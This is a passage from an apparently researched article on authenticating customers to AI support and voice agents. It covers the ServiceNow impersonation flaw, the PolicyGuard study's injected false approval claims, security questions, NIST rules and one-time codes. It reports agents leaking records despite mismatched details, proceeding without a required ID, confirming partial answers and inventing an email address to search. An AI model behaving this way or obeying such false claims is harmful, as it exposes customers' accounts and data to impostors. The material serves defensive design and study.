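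No one is known to have exploited the flaw. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company had no evidence of exploitation before the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes a January 14 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". This is only moderately reassuring because, as Costello told TechInformed, conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started the conversation, so an investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address. In June 2026, ServiceNow disclosed that someone had apparently used a bug in another part of its software to reach customer data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*). The company gave few details, and there is no basis for counting the incident as a use of Costello's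 flaw.

None of this required deceiving a language model. The platform identified the speaker to the agent as a particular employee, and the agent had no reason to doubt it. Even a model as cautious as Claude was in Abbas and Xu's experiment would have had an authoritative but incorrect record to rely on, so making a model more suspicious of what people say would not have helped.

An accurate assurance field would have shown that the sender had supplied an email address but no proof of identity, and a tool that required more could have refused the request. If a visitor gives a verified customer's email address without proving that it is theirs, Zendesk instead creates a new, unauthenticated record that leaves out the address. Staff at the business using Zendesk can still merge the two records by hand, so Zendesk recommends training them to check the person's identity first.

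The AI agents made the consequences much worse. AppOmni considers the risk from the two weaknesses alone relatively small, since an impostor could do little more than send messages in someone else's name. But ServiceNow also supplied an agent that could create records almost anywhere in the system, and Costello used it in his demonstration to gain full administrator access. ServiceNow has since replaced the shared secret and removed that agent. AppOmni warns that organizations may have built the same weaknesses into their own integrations. It advises them to require a second factor when linking accounts, review new agents before use and switch off any that nobody needs.

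### Rules that depend on what people said

Code can easily compare two customer numbers. Many company rules are harder to check because they concern the conversation. For example, the agent may have to offer insurance before booking a flight, or get a clear "yes" before canceling one. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested whether a second language model could enforce such rules. It covers company policy in general, which may include identity checks.

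One study compared two kinds of guard that act just before a tool changes the database. ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues published in 2025, is fixed code that a model generates in advance from the company's policy. It checks the details of each tool call but has no access to the conversation. PolicyGuard is a second model that takes the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool as input. It either allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent a list of what is missing.

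The main test used 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. The agent should refuse the request in 24 of them and carry it out in the other 26. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if all four runs succeeded. PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent it was checking.

| Agent's model | Guard | All tasks | Correct refusals (of 24) | Completed requests (of 26) |
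|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46% | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 52% | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 78% | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44% | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 60% | 24 | 6 |

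PolicyGuard's advantage over an agent without a guard comes almost entirely from refusals. With GPT 5.4 and Gemini, the agent completed no more legitimate tasks on all four runs than it did without a guard. ToolGuard's losses come from blocking too much. It blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, and the number of legitimate tasks Claude completed fell from 13 to 5.

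The samples are small. Claude's gain of six percentage points is three tasks, and the evidence for an improvement is stronger for the three models together than for each one separately. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard's net gain was one task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom. A separate checker did seem to help on the airline tasks, where PolicyGuard reached 58%, compared with 50% when GPT 5.4 reviewed its own tool calls using the same policy and checklist.

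Kang and colleagues also explain why a guard that sees only the tool call must make mistakes. Let A be the call, H the history of the conversation, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. If the guard estimates this probability from A alone, its smallest possible average squared error is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

The first term is the error that would remain even with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring that history. Suppose that half of all cancellation calls follow a clear "yes" from the customer, and that all the calls look identical. A guard with access only to the call can do no better than predict a 50% chance that the customer said yes, for an average squared error of 0.25. A guard that also has the conversation could reduce this to zero. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a simpler version of PolicyGuard,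 the agent completed a legitimate task in none of 104 runs, compared with 26% of runs when the guard had the dialogue.

This argument against fixed code is weaker for identity than it may appear. For identity, the relevant history is whether the claimant has authenticated, and as whom. Verified session state records this in a few fields, which ordinary code can read alongside the tool call. Code has no comparable field for whether the agent offered insurance, unless someone adds one.

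A guard that reads the conversation also reads whatever the claimant puts in it. Kang and colleagues tested this on the 24 tasks that called for a refusal, again with GPT 5.4. They added a false claim of supervisor approval, a false claim that the customer had already verified her identity, or a false approval in the data a tool returned.

| False claim | Correct refusals without a guard (of 24) | Correct refusals with PolicyGuard (of 24) |
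|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 |
| Supervisor's approval | 18 | 21 |
| Identity already verified | 17 | 23 |
| Approval in a tool's data | 16 | 22 |

PolicyGuard did better than no guard in every case, but Kang and colleagues are generous in saying that it "preserves its refusal accuracy", since it was perfect only without the false claims. They do not report these tests for ToolGuard. The tests also do not isolate the case that matters most for authentication, in which a request would be acceptable if it came from the account holder and the only question is whether it did.

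A larger gap for this purpose is that PolicyGuard checks only tool calls that change something and lets lookups through. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies could add checks at every turn, which would require more model calls. But an impostor may want only a lookup from a billing agent. PolicyGuard would not have examined the call for Maria's mother's bill, whereas comparing that call with the verified session state would have blocked it.

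## Security questions and personal details

The verified session state protects Maria Jensen's mother only if it names the right person, which depends on what evidence the verifier accepted. On the phone, companies often ask for facts about the customer, a method called knowledge-based authentication. It needs no app or second device and fits easily into a conversation, so it is an obvious choice for a conversational agent. But it can show only that the claimant knows the facts, and other people may know them too.

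### Where the questions come from

Some answers are set at enrollment, when the customer picks a question, such as the name of her first pet, and records an answer to repeat later. Bonneau, Just and Matthews (2010), in *What's in a Name?*, estimated that roughly 70% of such questions ask for the name of a person, pet or place. Many of the rest ask for favorites, such as a film or a singer, which the paper excluded from its analysis as too easy to guess.

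Other questions use details already in the account, as do Rory's three items, which include the account number and postal code. The retail agents in τ-Voice, a test of voice agents by Ray and colleagues, look customers up by email address, or by name and zip code. The customer has nothing extra to set up or remember, but many of these details appear on her bills, parcels and receipts.

A company can also generate questions from credit files or public records, for instance by asking which of five streets the claimant once lived on. This works even for someone the company has never dealt with, but the answers are in files outside the company's control. Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite earlier researchers who deduced the mothers' maiden names of at least 30% of Texas residents from birth and marriage records.

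### What people guess and forget

Most of the measurements are more than a decade old and concern enrollment questions on websites. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used for resetting webmail passwords. Acquaintances whom participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the participants' answers correctly. Trying the five most popular answers among other participants worked for 13% of answers, although Schechter and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants living in the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

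Google later published a much larger study of its own users, *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), which analyzed hundreds of millions of answers to security questions. To measure recall, the study used about 11 million account recovery attempts from 2013, according to the paper's slides. About 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not give their answer when they needed it. Codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time.

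Some answers were very common. *New Research*, Google's announcement of the study (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), reports that a single guess, "pizza", had a 19.7% chance of matching an English speaker's favorite food. With ten guesses, the chance of naming a Korean speaker's city of birth was 39%.

Users often couldn't remember the answers to questions with more varied answers. Only 22% could recall their library card number, and 9% their frequent flyer number. A single guess at the frequent flyer number still had a 4.2% chance of success among English speakers, according to *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), a blog summary of the Google paper. Numbers that airlines assign should almost never match, but many users had made up an answer, and they tended to make up the same ones. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted giving false answers said they had done so to make their answers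 harder to guess.

Answers also go out of date. Users recalled their favorite food 74% of the time after one month but only 47% after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues concluded that it was "next to impossible" to find questions both secure and memorable.

### Three guesses

The chance of guessing an answer depends mostly on how common the commonest answers are. Suppose a verifier allows three attempts, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of people who give the three most popular answers. An impostor who knows nothing about the customer does best by trying those three, and succeeds with probability

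λ₃ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃.

Bonneau, Just and Matthews express this in bits, as the length of a random key that would be equally hard to guess in three attempts. If the figure is b bits, the chance of success is 3/2ᵇ. For US surnames, b is 7.2, so the chance is about 2%. The table applies the same conversion to other kinds of answers in their data.

| Kind of answer | Bits | Chance of success in three guesses |
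|---|---|---|
| Surname, South Korea | 2.7 | 46% |
| City, UK | 4.4 | 14% |
| Male first name, US | 5.2 | 8% |
| Pet's name, Los Angeles | 6.5 | 3% |
| Surname, US | 7.2 | 2% |
| Full name, Facebook users | 14.0 | 0.02% |

A 2% chance of success per account means about 200 successes across 10,000 accounts, even though it may seem acceptable for one account. A limit on attempts per account does little to prevent this, because an impostor who doesn't care whose account it is can move on to another after three failures.

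These figures come from population records and public profiles, not from answers people gave to a verifier. They may overstate how secure the questions are, because in Google's later data real answers were easier to guess than the distribution of surnames implied, partly because some people gave false answers.

A company can make answers more varied by rejecting some of the popular ones at enrollment. Bonneau, Just and Matthews calculated that rejecting 10% of surname answers would make three guesses about twelve times less likely to succeed, a gain of 3.6 bits. The burden would fall very unevenly, however, because the company would have to reject the answer "Smith" from 94% of the people who gave it.

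### What a second question adds

If the answers to two security questions are unrelated, the chance of guessing both is the chance of guessing one multiplied by the chance of guessing the other. With three guesses at each, an attacker would have a 2% chance of guessing a US surname, such as a mother's maiden name or a favorite teacher's name, and a 0.04% chance, or one in 2,500, of guessing two.

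Genuine customers have to answer both questions correctly too. Bursztein and Caron calculated how often they would do so for the two questions whose answers Google's users found easiest to remember.

| Question | Impostor guesses it in ten attempts | User recalls it |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% | 74% |
| Both | 1% | 59% |

The combined 1% is the product of the other two figures, so it is correct only if getting one answer right makes an impostor no more likely to get the other right. That assumption is reasonable for an impostor who guesses blindly, but not for one who has a stolen customer record containing both answers.

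Suppose an impostor has a stolen record of the answers with probability r, and otherwise guesses each answer correctly with probability g. The chance of passing one question is r + (1 − r)g, and the chance of passing two is r + (1 − r)g². If r is 10% and g is 2%, these come to 11.8% and 10.0%. The second question makes a blind guesser fifty times less likely to succeed, but it reduces the overall risk by only about 15%. A third question would make almost no further difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the stolen record.

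The 10% is only an illustration. None of the studies above measured how often impostors with stolen records get past a company's questions, which is probably the number a company would most like to know. But answers do leak. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* examined a database from an online dating site that contained 3.9 million answers in plain text. A person can change a leaked password, but not her date of birth or her mother's maiden name.

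Account details, such as the last four digits of a payment card, can be much harder to guess than a surname. Three guesses have a 0.03% chance of success if the digits are evenly distributed. But anyone who finds a receipt may have them. For Rory's three items, the guessing studies therefore matter less than how many people have seen one of Maria Jensen's bills.

### When a language model checks the answers

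The old weaknesses of security questions may get worse if a company has the model, rather than ordinary software, compare the answers with the record. Researchers have tested whether models notice mismatches. The evidence on hints and exposed answers consists of individual transcripts, and the effect of handling many calls at once is an inference.

**Lenient matching.** In *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle conflicting information, a simulated retail customer gives details that don't match the company's records. The agent should notice the mismatch and ask about it before continuing. Agents often failed to, even when the mismatch was explicit, and then disclosed names, addresses and order histories from the synthetic profiles. They did about equally badly whether the customer had one simple delivery question or three complicated returns and exchanges, so workload does not seem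 to explain the failures.

That test used clear mismatches. Models would probably also accept near misses, such as "Jansen" for "Jensen", but this is an inference. If a verifier treats five spellings of a surname as the same, three guesses can cover fifteen spellings. With a fixed rule like the one in Rory's name check, a developer can calculate how much this tolerance helps an attacker, but a model may be more lenient with a caller who sounds upset.

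A model can also continue when a customer doesn't provide a required detail. In an example from *Beyond IVR* (2026), a test of whether support agents follow company procedures, a customer doesn't have their ID and asks to move on. An agent running on GPT-4o with a fixed prompt said this was no problem and offered to check for an outage or discuss upgrades. That broke the company's procedure, though an outage check would probably be harmless without authentication. An agent with a "dynamic" prompt refused to continue without the ID, even though it ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

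**Hints in conversation.** People confirm things to each other as they talk, and models have learned to do the same. In a simulated call in *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, the agent responds to a case number with "Thanks, that matches our records" and then asks for a name and date of birth. When the caller objects, the agent politely insists on both, but it has already revealed that the case number is correct.

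Confirming items separately makes guessing much easier. Suppose a verifier asks for a birthday (365 possible values) and a four-digit number (10,000). An attacker would have to try up to 3.65 million combinations if the verifier reveals only whether both are right, but at most 10,365 values if it confirms each one. NIST's guideline on opening accounts requires the service to keep unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were accurate (Temoshok and colleagues). Rory's prompt also forbids the agent from offering a corrected account number. Meyer and colleagues presumably included this rule because a helpful model might offer one.

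**Answers in the model's context.** A model that compares a claimant's answers with the record needs the record in its input. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), for example, a customer supplied an email address, a billing address and a phone number. The model found that the email and billing addresses matched and that the database listed no phone number. It treated two matches as enough under the company's policy.

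That may have been a correct reading of the policy. But the same record in the model's input also showed that the company had rated this customer a "critical" risk and put them on a watchlist. The model generated a reminder not to share this, and the transcript shows no leak. Still, only the model's own behavior protected the correct answers and the internal notes. A separate verification tool like Rory's would have kept both out of the model's input.

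The number of staff at a human call center limits how many calls it can take, and therefore how many guesses attackers can make. An AI agent that answers every call immediately removes much of that limit. It also has no colleagues who might mention a similar suspicious call. No study cited here has measured the effect, but the 200 successes in 10,000 accounts become more realistic when attackers don't have to wait on hold.

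NIST requires password verifiers to limit failed attempts on each account, so a caller should not get three new guesses by calling again. To catch someone who tries a few guesses on each of many accounts, a company also has to count failures across accounts, for example by the caller's phone number.

### When the agent mishears the right answer

Questions can also fail when the genuine customer remembers every answer, because a voice agent has to hear the answers correctly. τ-Voice, by Ray and colleagues, provides some of the most detailed evidence. Most of the team works at Sierra, which sells customer service agents. They tested voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, and counted a task as complete only if the agent made the right changes to the database.

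The voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks in clean audio, with American accents and no background noise or interruptions. They completed between 26% and 38% with varied accents, noise, dropouts and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Hearing explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5 could also reason before replying. GPT-4.1, a text model without that ability, completed 54%, only slightly more than the best voice agent in clean audio.

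Two raters then examined 91 failed calls to find the first serious error in each. They chose tasks that text models could complete but most voice agents could not, and tasks that most voice agents completed only in clean audio.

| First serious error | Tasks that failed in clean audio (43 calls) | Tasks that failed only in realistic audio (48 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning or actions | 13 | 16 |
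| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent unresponsive or too slow | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated customer | 9 | 5 |

Authentication was the main bottleneck overall and in each group. These counts don't give its exact share, because the categories describe the type of error rather than the stage of the call. Authentication remained the bottleneck even though Ray and colleagues had prompted the agents to ask again for the spelling whenever it failed.

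In one call, the agent made up an email address and searched for it before the customer had given any personal details. The search found no account, but a more common address might have matched a stranger's. The customer could not remember her email address, so she gave her name and zip code, and the agent found her account. It later read out her full home address. The policy allowed this, but anyone who knew her name and zip code could have learned her street address the same way, and another company might then accept that address as proof of identity.

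Bogavelli and colleagues found a similar link between transcription accuracy and task completion in cascades, which transcribe the caller's speech first. Systems that correctly transcribed at least 70% of important names and codes completed 60% of tasks on average, compared with 37% for the rest. The correlation between accuracy and completion was 0.93. Better transcription may not explain the whole difference, since the more accurate systems could also have had better language models.

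Voice agents have improved quickly since then. In a later post, Ray and colleagues' company reports that the best τ-Voice score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The 67% score is probably for realistic audio, because the post gives the latest gain as 29 points and the best earlier score under those conditions was 38%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for the same xAI model, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Both figures are well above March's results and well below the text score. Better hearing would lock out fewer genuine customers, but it would not stop an impostor who has the right answers.

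### What the rules allow

NIST's volume on authentication (Temoshok and colleagues) lists what a service may accept at each level. Even at AAL1, the lowest, the list includes passwords, one-time codes and cryptographic keys, but not security questions. A company couldn't treat a postal code as a password either, because a password used alone must have at least 15 characters and be impractical for an impostor to discover. Verifiers also must not prompt users to base their passwords on security questions. By this standard, Rory's three items don't amount to authentication at any level.

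The volume on identity proofing prohibits using knowledge-based methods to verify identity when an account opens. It lets services use them as a signal in fraud management, alongside checks such as whether somebody has recently moved a phone number to a new device. The authentication volume adds that such signals can reduce the risk of a mistake but cannot replace an authentication factor or raise the assurance level.

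A similar restriction is law for US phone companies. In 2007, the telecom regulator, the FCC, acted against "pretexters", who impersonated customers to get their call records, and against data brokers who offered such records within hours or days. Under the resulting rule, a carrier may discuss call records with a caller only after the caller gives a password. The carrier may not prompt for the password by asking for "readily available biographical information" or account information.

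eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information* (2017), the online text of the rule, defines both terms. The biographical kind includes a Social Security number or its last four digits, a mother's maiden name, a home address and a date of birth. Account information includes the account number and the amount of the bill. If Rory worked for a phone company, it could not release call records on the strength of an account number, a name and the amount of the last bill.

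A customer without a password can still get her records. The carrier may send them to an address that has been on her account for at least 30 days, or call her back at the phone number it provides service for. Either way, the information goes to the account holder, even if someone else requested it. The carrier may also discuss a call that the customer can describe without the carrier's help.

The rule requires a password only for call records. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Toughens Telephone Privacy Requirements* (2007), a carrier may disclose other account data, such as the remaining minutes on a plan, without a password, but it must still authenticate the customer. Business customers with a dedicated representative can agree to different arrangements by contract. The rule does not cover utilities, shops or banks.

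A newer provision on moving a phone number to another SIM card goes further. It bars carriers from accepting biographical information, account information, recent payments or call records as evidence of identity. It also requires them to keep employees from seeing a caller's records until they have authenticated the caller. For an AI agent, the equivalent is keeping the answers out of the model's context. As of June 2026, carriers did not yet have to comply, because the provision had no compliance date.

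### Keeping the questions as a supplement

Bonneau, Caron and colleagues found that security questions still had some value when combined with other signals, and Google did not accept an answer alone to recover an account. Questions cost little, and they work for a customer who has no smartphone or has left it at home. They also stop people who know only the customer's name, which would otherwise be enough to get in.

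The strength of a correct answer as evidence depends on who is likely to be calling. The odds calculation from the developer test applies here. It assumes that 60% of account holders remember the answer, as in Google's US data. If every impostor has to guess a surname, with a 2% chance of being right, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 30. If one impostor in ten has a stolen record, the factor falls to about 5. If all of them do, it is 0.6, and a correct answer becomes slight evidence that the caller is an impostor, because impostors with the record always answer correctly and some account holders forget.

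A wrong answer is also weak evidence. With the same numbers, 40% of account holders and 98% of guessers fail, so a failure multiplies the odds that the person is an impostor by only about two and a half. An agent that treated every wrong answer as attempted fraud would accuse many forgetful customers.

A company can reasonably use personal details to find the right account and to approve requests that would do little harm if an impostor made them. For example, an electricity company might let a caller who gives a customer's account number and postal code report a power cut at the customer's address, or have a copy of the bill sent to the email address already on file. An impostor would gain almost nothing from either. The company would need stronger evidence before reading the bill aloud, changing that email address or paying a refund, however many personal questions the caller had answered.

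## One-time codes

A one-time code is a short random number that works once and expires within minutes. Personal details are weak evidence because other people can learn them in advance, but a one-time code doesn't exist until the company needs it, so a stolen customer file can't contain it. To answer correctly, the claimant needs access to wherever the company sent the code, usually a mobile phone.

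### From creation to cancellation

Suppose Maria Jensen phones her electricity company about a refund, and the company wants more than an account number. A check with a one-time code has five steps:

1. The verifier generates a random code.
2. It sends the code to the phone number already on Maria's account.
3. Maria reads the message and gives the code to the agent.
4. The verifier compares her answer with the code it sent.
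5. If they match, it cancels the code and records the result in the verified session state. If they don't, it adds one to a count of failures.

Temoshok and colleagues call this out-of-band authentication, because the code reaches Maria over a different channel from the conversation. Both channels may lead to the same phone, as when a text message arrives during a call, as long as the phone doesn't pass the code from one channel to the other without her taking part. Their main requirements follow.

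| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| At least six random digits | Makes guessing hard |
| Valid for at most 10 minutes | Makes a code found later useless |
| Works only once | Stops anyone from reusing an overheard code |
| At most 100 failures in a row | Limits guessing over time |
| A new code does not reset the failure count | Stops a guesser from getting around the limit |

A correct code proves only that the claimant can access messages sent to Maria's phone. Her son could pass the check if he had her phone.

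This check reaches only AAL1, not the AAL2 that Maria's bill requires, because the phone is one factor and Rory's three questions don't count as a second. The phone's screen lock doesn't count either, because the second factor has to be a separate step from unlocking the phone. A company can get two factors from one phone by delivering the code in an app that requires a PIN or fingerprint before showing it.

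Some apps produce codes without receiving any message. The app and the verifier share a secret key, and each combines it with the current time to calculate the same code, which changes at least every two minutes. Nobody can intercept the code on its way to the customer, but she can still read it out to the wrong person.

### How hard a code is to guess

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so three different guesses at one code have a 3 in a million chance of success. At NIST's limit of 100 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Temoshok and colleagues chose that limit as a compromise. Once an account reaches it, the verifier must disable the phone as an authenticator, so a lower limit would send more genuine customers into account recovery.

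The ceiling would achieve little if each new code reset the failure count. When every guess is at a fresh code, the chance of at least one success in k guesses is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ.

After 100 guesses, the chance of guessing the code is still about 0.01%. With a reset, the number of guesses would have no limit, and after 100,000 guesses the chance would be 9.5%.

As with security questions, an impostor can spread guesses over many accounts. The table shows the average number of successes across a million accounts, with the surname question from Bonneau, Just and Matthews for comparison.

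| What the impostor guesses | Guesses per account | Chance per account | Successes in a million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 3 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| Six-digit code | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Four-digit code | 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| US surname | 3 | 2% | 20,000 |

Three successes is the average, with about a 95% chance of getting into at least one account. But the verifier would have to send at least a million messages to customers who hadn't asked for them, which a company should notice if it counts failures across accounts. The four-digit row matters for voice agents because a company may be tempted to shorten its codes to make them easier to say.

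By the same arithmetic, ten attempts give a guesser a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so a company has little reason to lock out a caller whose code the agent has misheard three times. A strict limit also lets a malicious caller lock Maria out by failing on purpose. To make this less likely, Temoshok and colleagues suggest waiting times that grow with each failure, from 30 seconds up to an hour.

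### Text messages, phone calls and email

Codes sent by text message or read out in an automated call travel over the public phone network. In their NIST guideline, Temoshok and colleagues allow this only as a "restricted" method, the only one with that status at publication. An organization that uses it must assess and accept the risk, warn its users, offer them at least one unrestricted alternative, and have a plan in case NIST stops accepting the method.

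A one-time code sent to a phone number may reach the wrong person, because a carrier can move the number to another SIM card or another company. NIST advises verifiers to look for signs of a recent move before sending a code. Codes sent over the phone network are exempt from the encryption that NIST requires on other channels. NIST keeps the method because some public services still need it, although customers without mobile coverage may be unable to use it.

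Email is not acceptable for out-of-band authentication. If a password alone opens the mailbox, the code shows only that the claimant knows another password. Someone could also intercept the message at a mail server or reroute it. The ban does not cover codes that confirm a new email address or help a customer recover an account.

Ozil describes a ready-made check in Salesforce's Agentforce that emails the code. A private company may decide that an emailed code is good enough for changing a hotel booking, but under NIST's rules it isn't authentication at any level.

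### Approval without a code

Some companies send a notification to the customer's phone and ask her to tap "approve". In one version, the phone and the login window show the same number, and she confirms that they match. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept this method, because people approve requests without comparing the numbers. Impostors have exploited this with authentication fatigue attacks, in which they send so many requests that the account holder approves one to make them stop.

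NIST now requires the customer to carry a secret from one channel to the other, for instance by typing a number from the login window into the app. Picking the number from a short list doesn't count, because a customer who tapped at random would be right a third of the time with three choices, for example. Verifiers should also limit how many notifications they send between successful logins.

Accidental approvals could be a worse problem on a phone line than on a website. If an impostor calls the agent and claims to be Maria, a notification appears on her phone while she is doing something else, and one careless tap lets the impostor in. If the agent asked for a one-time code instead, the impostor would have to get the code from her.

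### Stolen numbers and relayed codes

The guessing figures assume that the impostor doesn't have the code. An impostor can get it through SIM swapping, in which the carrier moves the customer's phone number to a SIM card that the impostor controls. The codes then go to the impostor, however random they are.

An impostor can also persuade the customer to hand over the code. *BSP urges banks to replace OTPs with stronger security methods* (Solano, 2026) describes scammers in the Philippines who do this with deceptive links and fake customer service calls. *FBI says hackers have stolen $262 million in account takeover scams* (TechRadar, 2025) quotes a similar FBI warning about criminals who pose as bank employees or technical support.

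Making codes longer or having them expire sooner does little to prevent phishing. Temoshok and colleagues explain that a code entered by hand isn't tied to a particular session, so an impostor who obtains it can pass it on to the real service. NIST therefore doesn't count such codes as phishing-resistant.

US complaint figures give a rough idea of the scale of SIM swapping and account takeover. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 971 SIM-swap complaints. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) counts more than 5,100 account-takeover complaints between January and late November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. Full-year account-takeover losses were $359.7 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026).

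These numbers suggest, but don't prove, that deceiving customers is more common than taking over their phone numbers. Not every account takeover involves a one-time code, a victim of a SIM swap may report it as an account takeover, and many victims never complain to the FBI.

The odds calculation from the previous sections shows how much relayed codes matter. Suppose 80% of genuine customers return the code successfully, in line with Google's figure for text messages. Let c be the share of impostors who can obtain the code, and let the rest make three guesses. A correct code then multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by about

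0.8 / (c + 0.000003).

If no impostor can obtain the code, the factor is about 270,000. It falls to 800 if one in a thousand can and to 8 if one in ten can. A ten-digit code would barely change the last two figures. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that the strength of a code depends mostly on how often impostors obtain it. An impostor who has chosen one victim and is willing to call her is much more likely to succeed than one who is guessing.

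### Banks move away from text messages

Several banking regulators acted on these weaknesses in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, the central bank of the Philippines issued Circular 1213. It gave banks and e-wallets until June 25, 2026, to replace text and email codes for high-risk transactions, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP deadline for stronger digital banking authentication takes effect* (2026). The circular applies to institutions that process more than 75 million pesos in online transactions a month. Commsrisk's *Philippines to Phase Out SMS OTPs for Bank Transactions* quotes the circular's reasoning that institutions should limit methods that customers can share or others can intercept.

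Text codes remain legal there for low-risk activities. GMA News' *Why are OTPs being replaced?* counts transfers to other people and changes to a customer's phone number, email address or login details as high-risk transactions. Customers often ask service agents to make such changes. The rule concerns digital banking, though, and it is less clear how far it applies to phone requests.

The United Arab Emirates' central bank set an earlier deadline, requiring banks to phase out text and email codes by March 31, 2026. Customers now usually approve online payments in their bank's app, but Husain reports in *UAE banking explained* that Dubai Islamic Bank still let customers choose a text code in September.

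Israel's central bank has so far only required banks and card companies to consider alternatives to one-time codes. A quick change would be difficult, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Банк Израиля требует от кредитных компаний изменить механизмы подтверждения сделок* (2026), because ultra-Orthodox customers don't use smartphones and relatively few people are likely to have the card companies' apps. A company that runs a phone line may face the same problem, since customers without its app probably call more often than those with it.

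India still accepts text codes as a factor for digital payments, under rules from the Reserve Bank of India (2025) that have been in force since April 2026. Most payments need two different factors, and unless the customer presents her card in person, the proof of at least one must be unique to the transaction. Breaking one factor must not weaken the other. By that standard, a password that Maria can reset with a text code adds little when the other factor is a text code, because whoever controls her number can get past both. A bank that breaks the rules must fully compensate any customer who loses money as a result.

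Microsoft (2026) has also stopped presenting text and voice codes as secure in Entra ID, its login service for organizations. The default is now passkeys, which use cryptographic keys that nobody can read out over the phone. Microsoft will stop delivering the codes itself in February 2027 for most users and in July for the rest. Organizations that still want them will have to use another provider.

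The replacements also have weaknesses. GCash, a payment app in the Philippines, now delivers codes inside its app and advertises "one-tap authentication" so that customers don't have to type them, according to Business Diary's *GCash rolls out in-app OTPs via push notifications to combat phishing scams* (2026). This protects against SIM swaps, but if customers only have to tap, the method has the flaw that led NIST to reject simple approvals. The UAE apps that Husain describes at least show the customer what she is about to pay for, and many ask for a fingerprint or face scan. An impostor can't supply the customer's fingerprint but might still persuade her to provide it.

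### When an agent asks for the code

In *Designing Secure Caller Identity Authentication Flows for Voice Agents*, Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski describe how a voice agent can run such a check. They work for ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. Like the Agentforce check, their design uses one tool to send the code and another to check it, but the customer says the code aloud. The caller reaches the part of the system that can access accounts only if the check succeeds.

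The correct code, like the answers to security questions, should stay out of the model's input, so the tool that sends the code should report only that it has sent a message.

Once the customer says the code, however, it appears in the call recording, the transcript, the model's input and probably the log of tool calls. This is mostly harmless after a successful check, because the verifier has already canceled the code. But if the agent mishears a digit or Maria hangs up too soon, the code remains valid, and an employee with access to live transcripts could use it before it expires. The verifier should therefore cancel any open code when the call ends, and the company's software should remove codes from stored transcripts. Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski recommend a lifetime of three to five minutes, which also leaves less time for misuse.

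Keypad entry avoids much of this exposure. The phone system can convert the tones to digits and pass them directly to the verifier, so neither the transcription software nor the model handles the code. Keypad entry also prevents mishearing and keeps people nearby from overhearing the code. In a chat window, a separate entry field can likewise keep the code from the model. The call recording may still contain the tones unless the phone system removes them. Some customers will find a keypad hard to use during a call, so they should still be able to speak the code instead.

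Anyone who can choose where the code is sent can defeat the check. In Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski's design, the code goes to the customer's "preferred channel", either text message or email. Letting the customer choose between two addresses already on file is reasonable, apart from NIST's objection to email, but the model should not be able to supply a new one. The tool that sends the code should take Maria's phone number from the company's records, just as the billing tool takes her customer number from the verified session state. Otherwise an impostor could give a new phone number for her, and returning the code would prove only that the impostor controls that number.

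Temoshok and colleagues treat changing a registered phone number as adding a new authenticator. The customer must first authenticate at the highest level her account supports, or at the level of the new authenticator if that is lower. The company must then notify her through a separate channel. A caller who can't authenticate because she has lost her old phone needs account recovery, and the agent shouldn't make an exception just because her story is plausible.

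An agent can compare the number a call appears to come from with the customer's record without asking her anything, but this check can't replace a code because callers can falsify the number. Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski advise companies to use it only if the customer has agreed to it in advance or if they combine it with another method.

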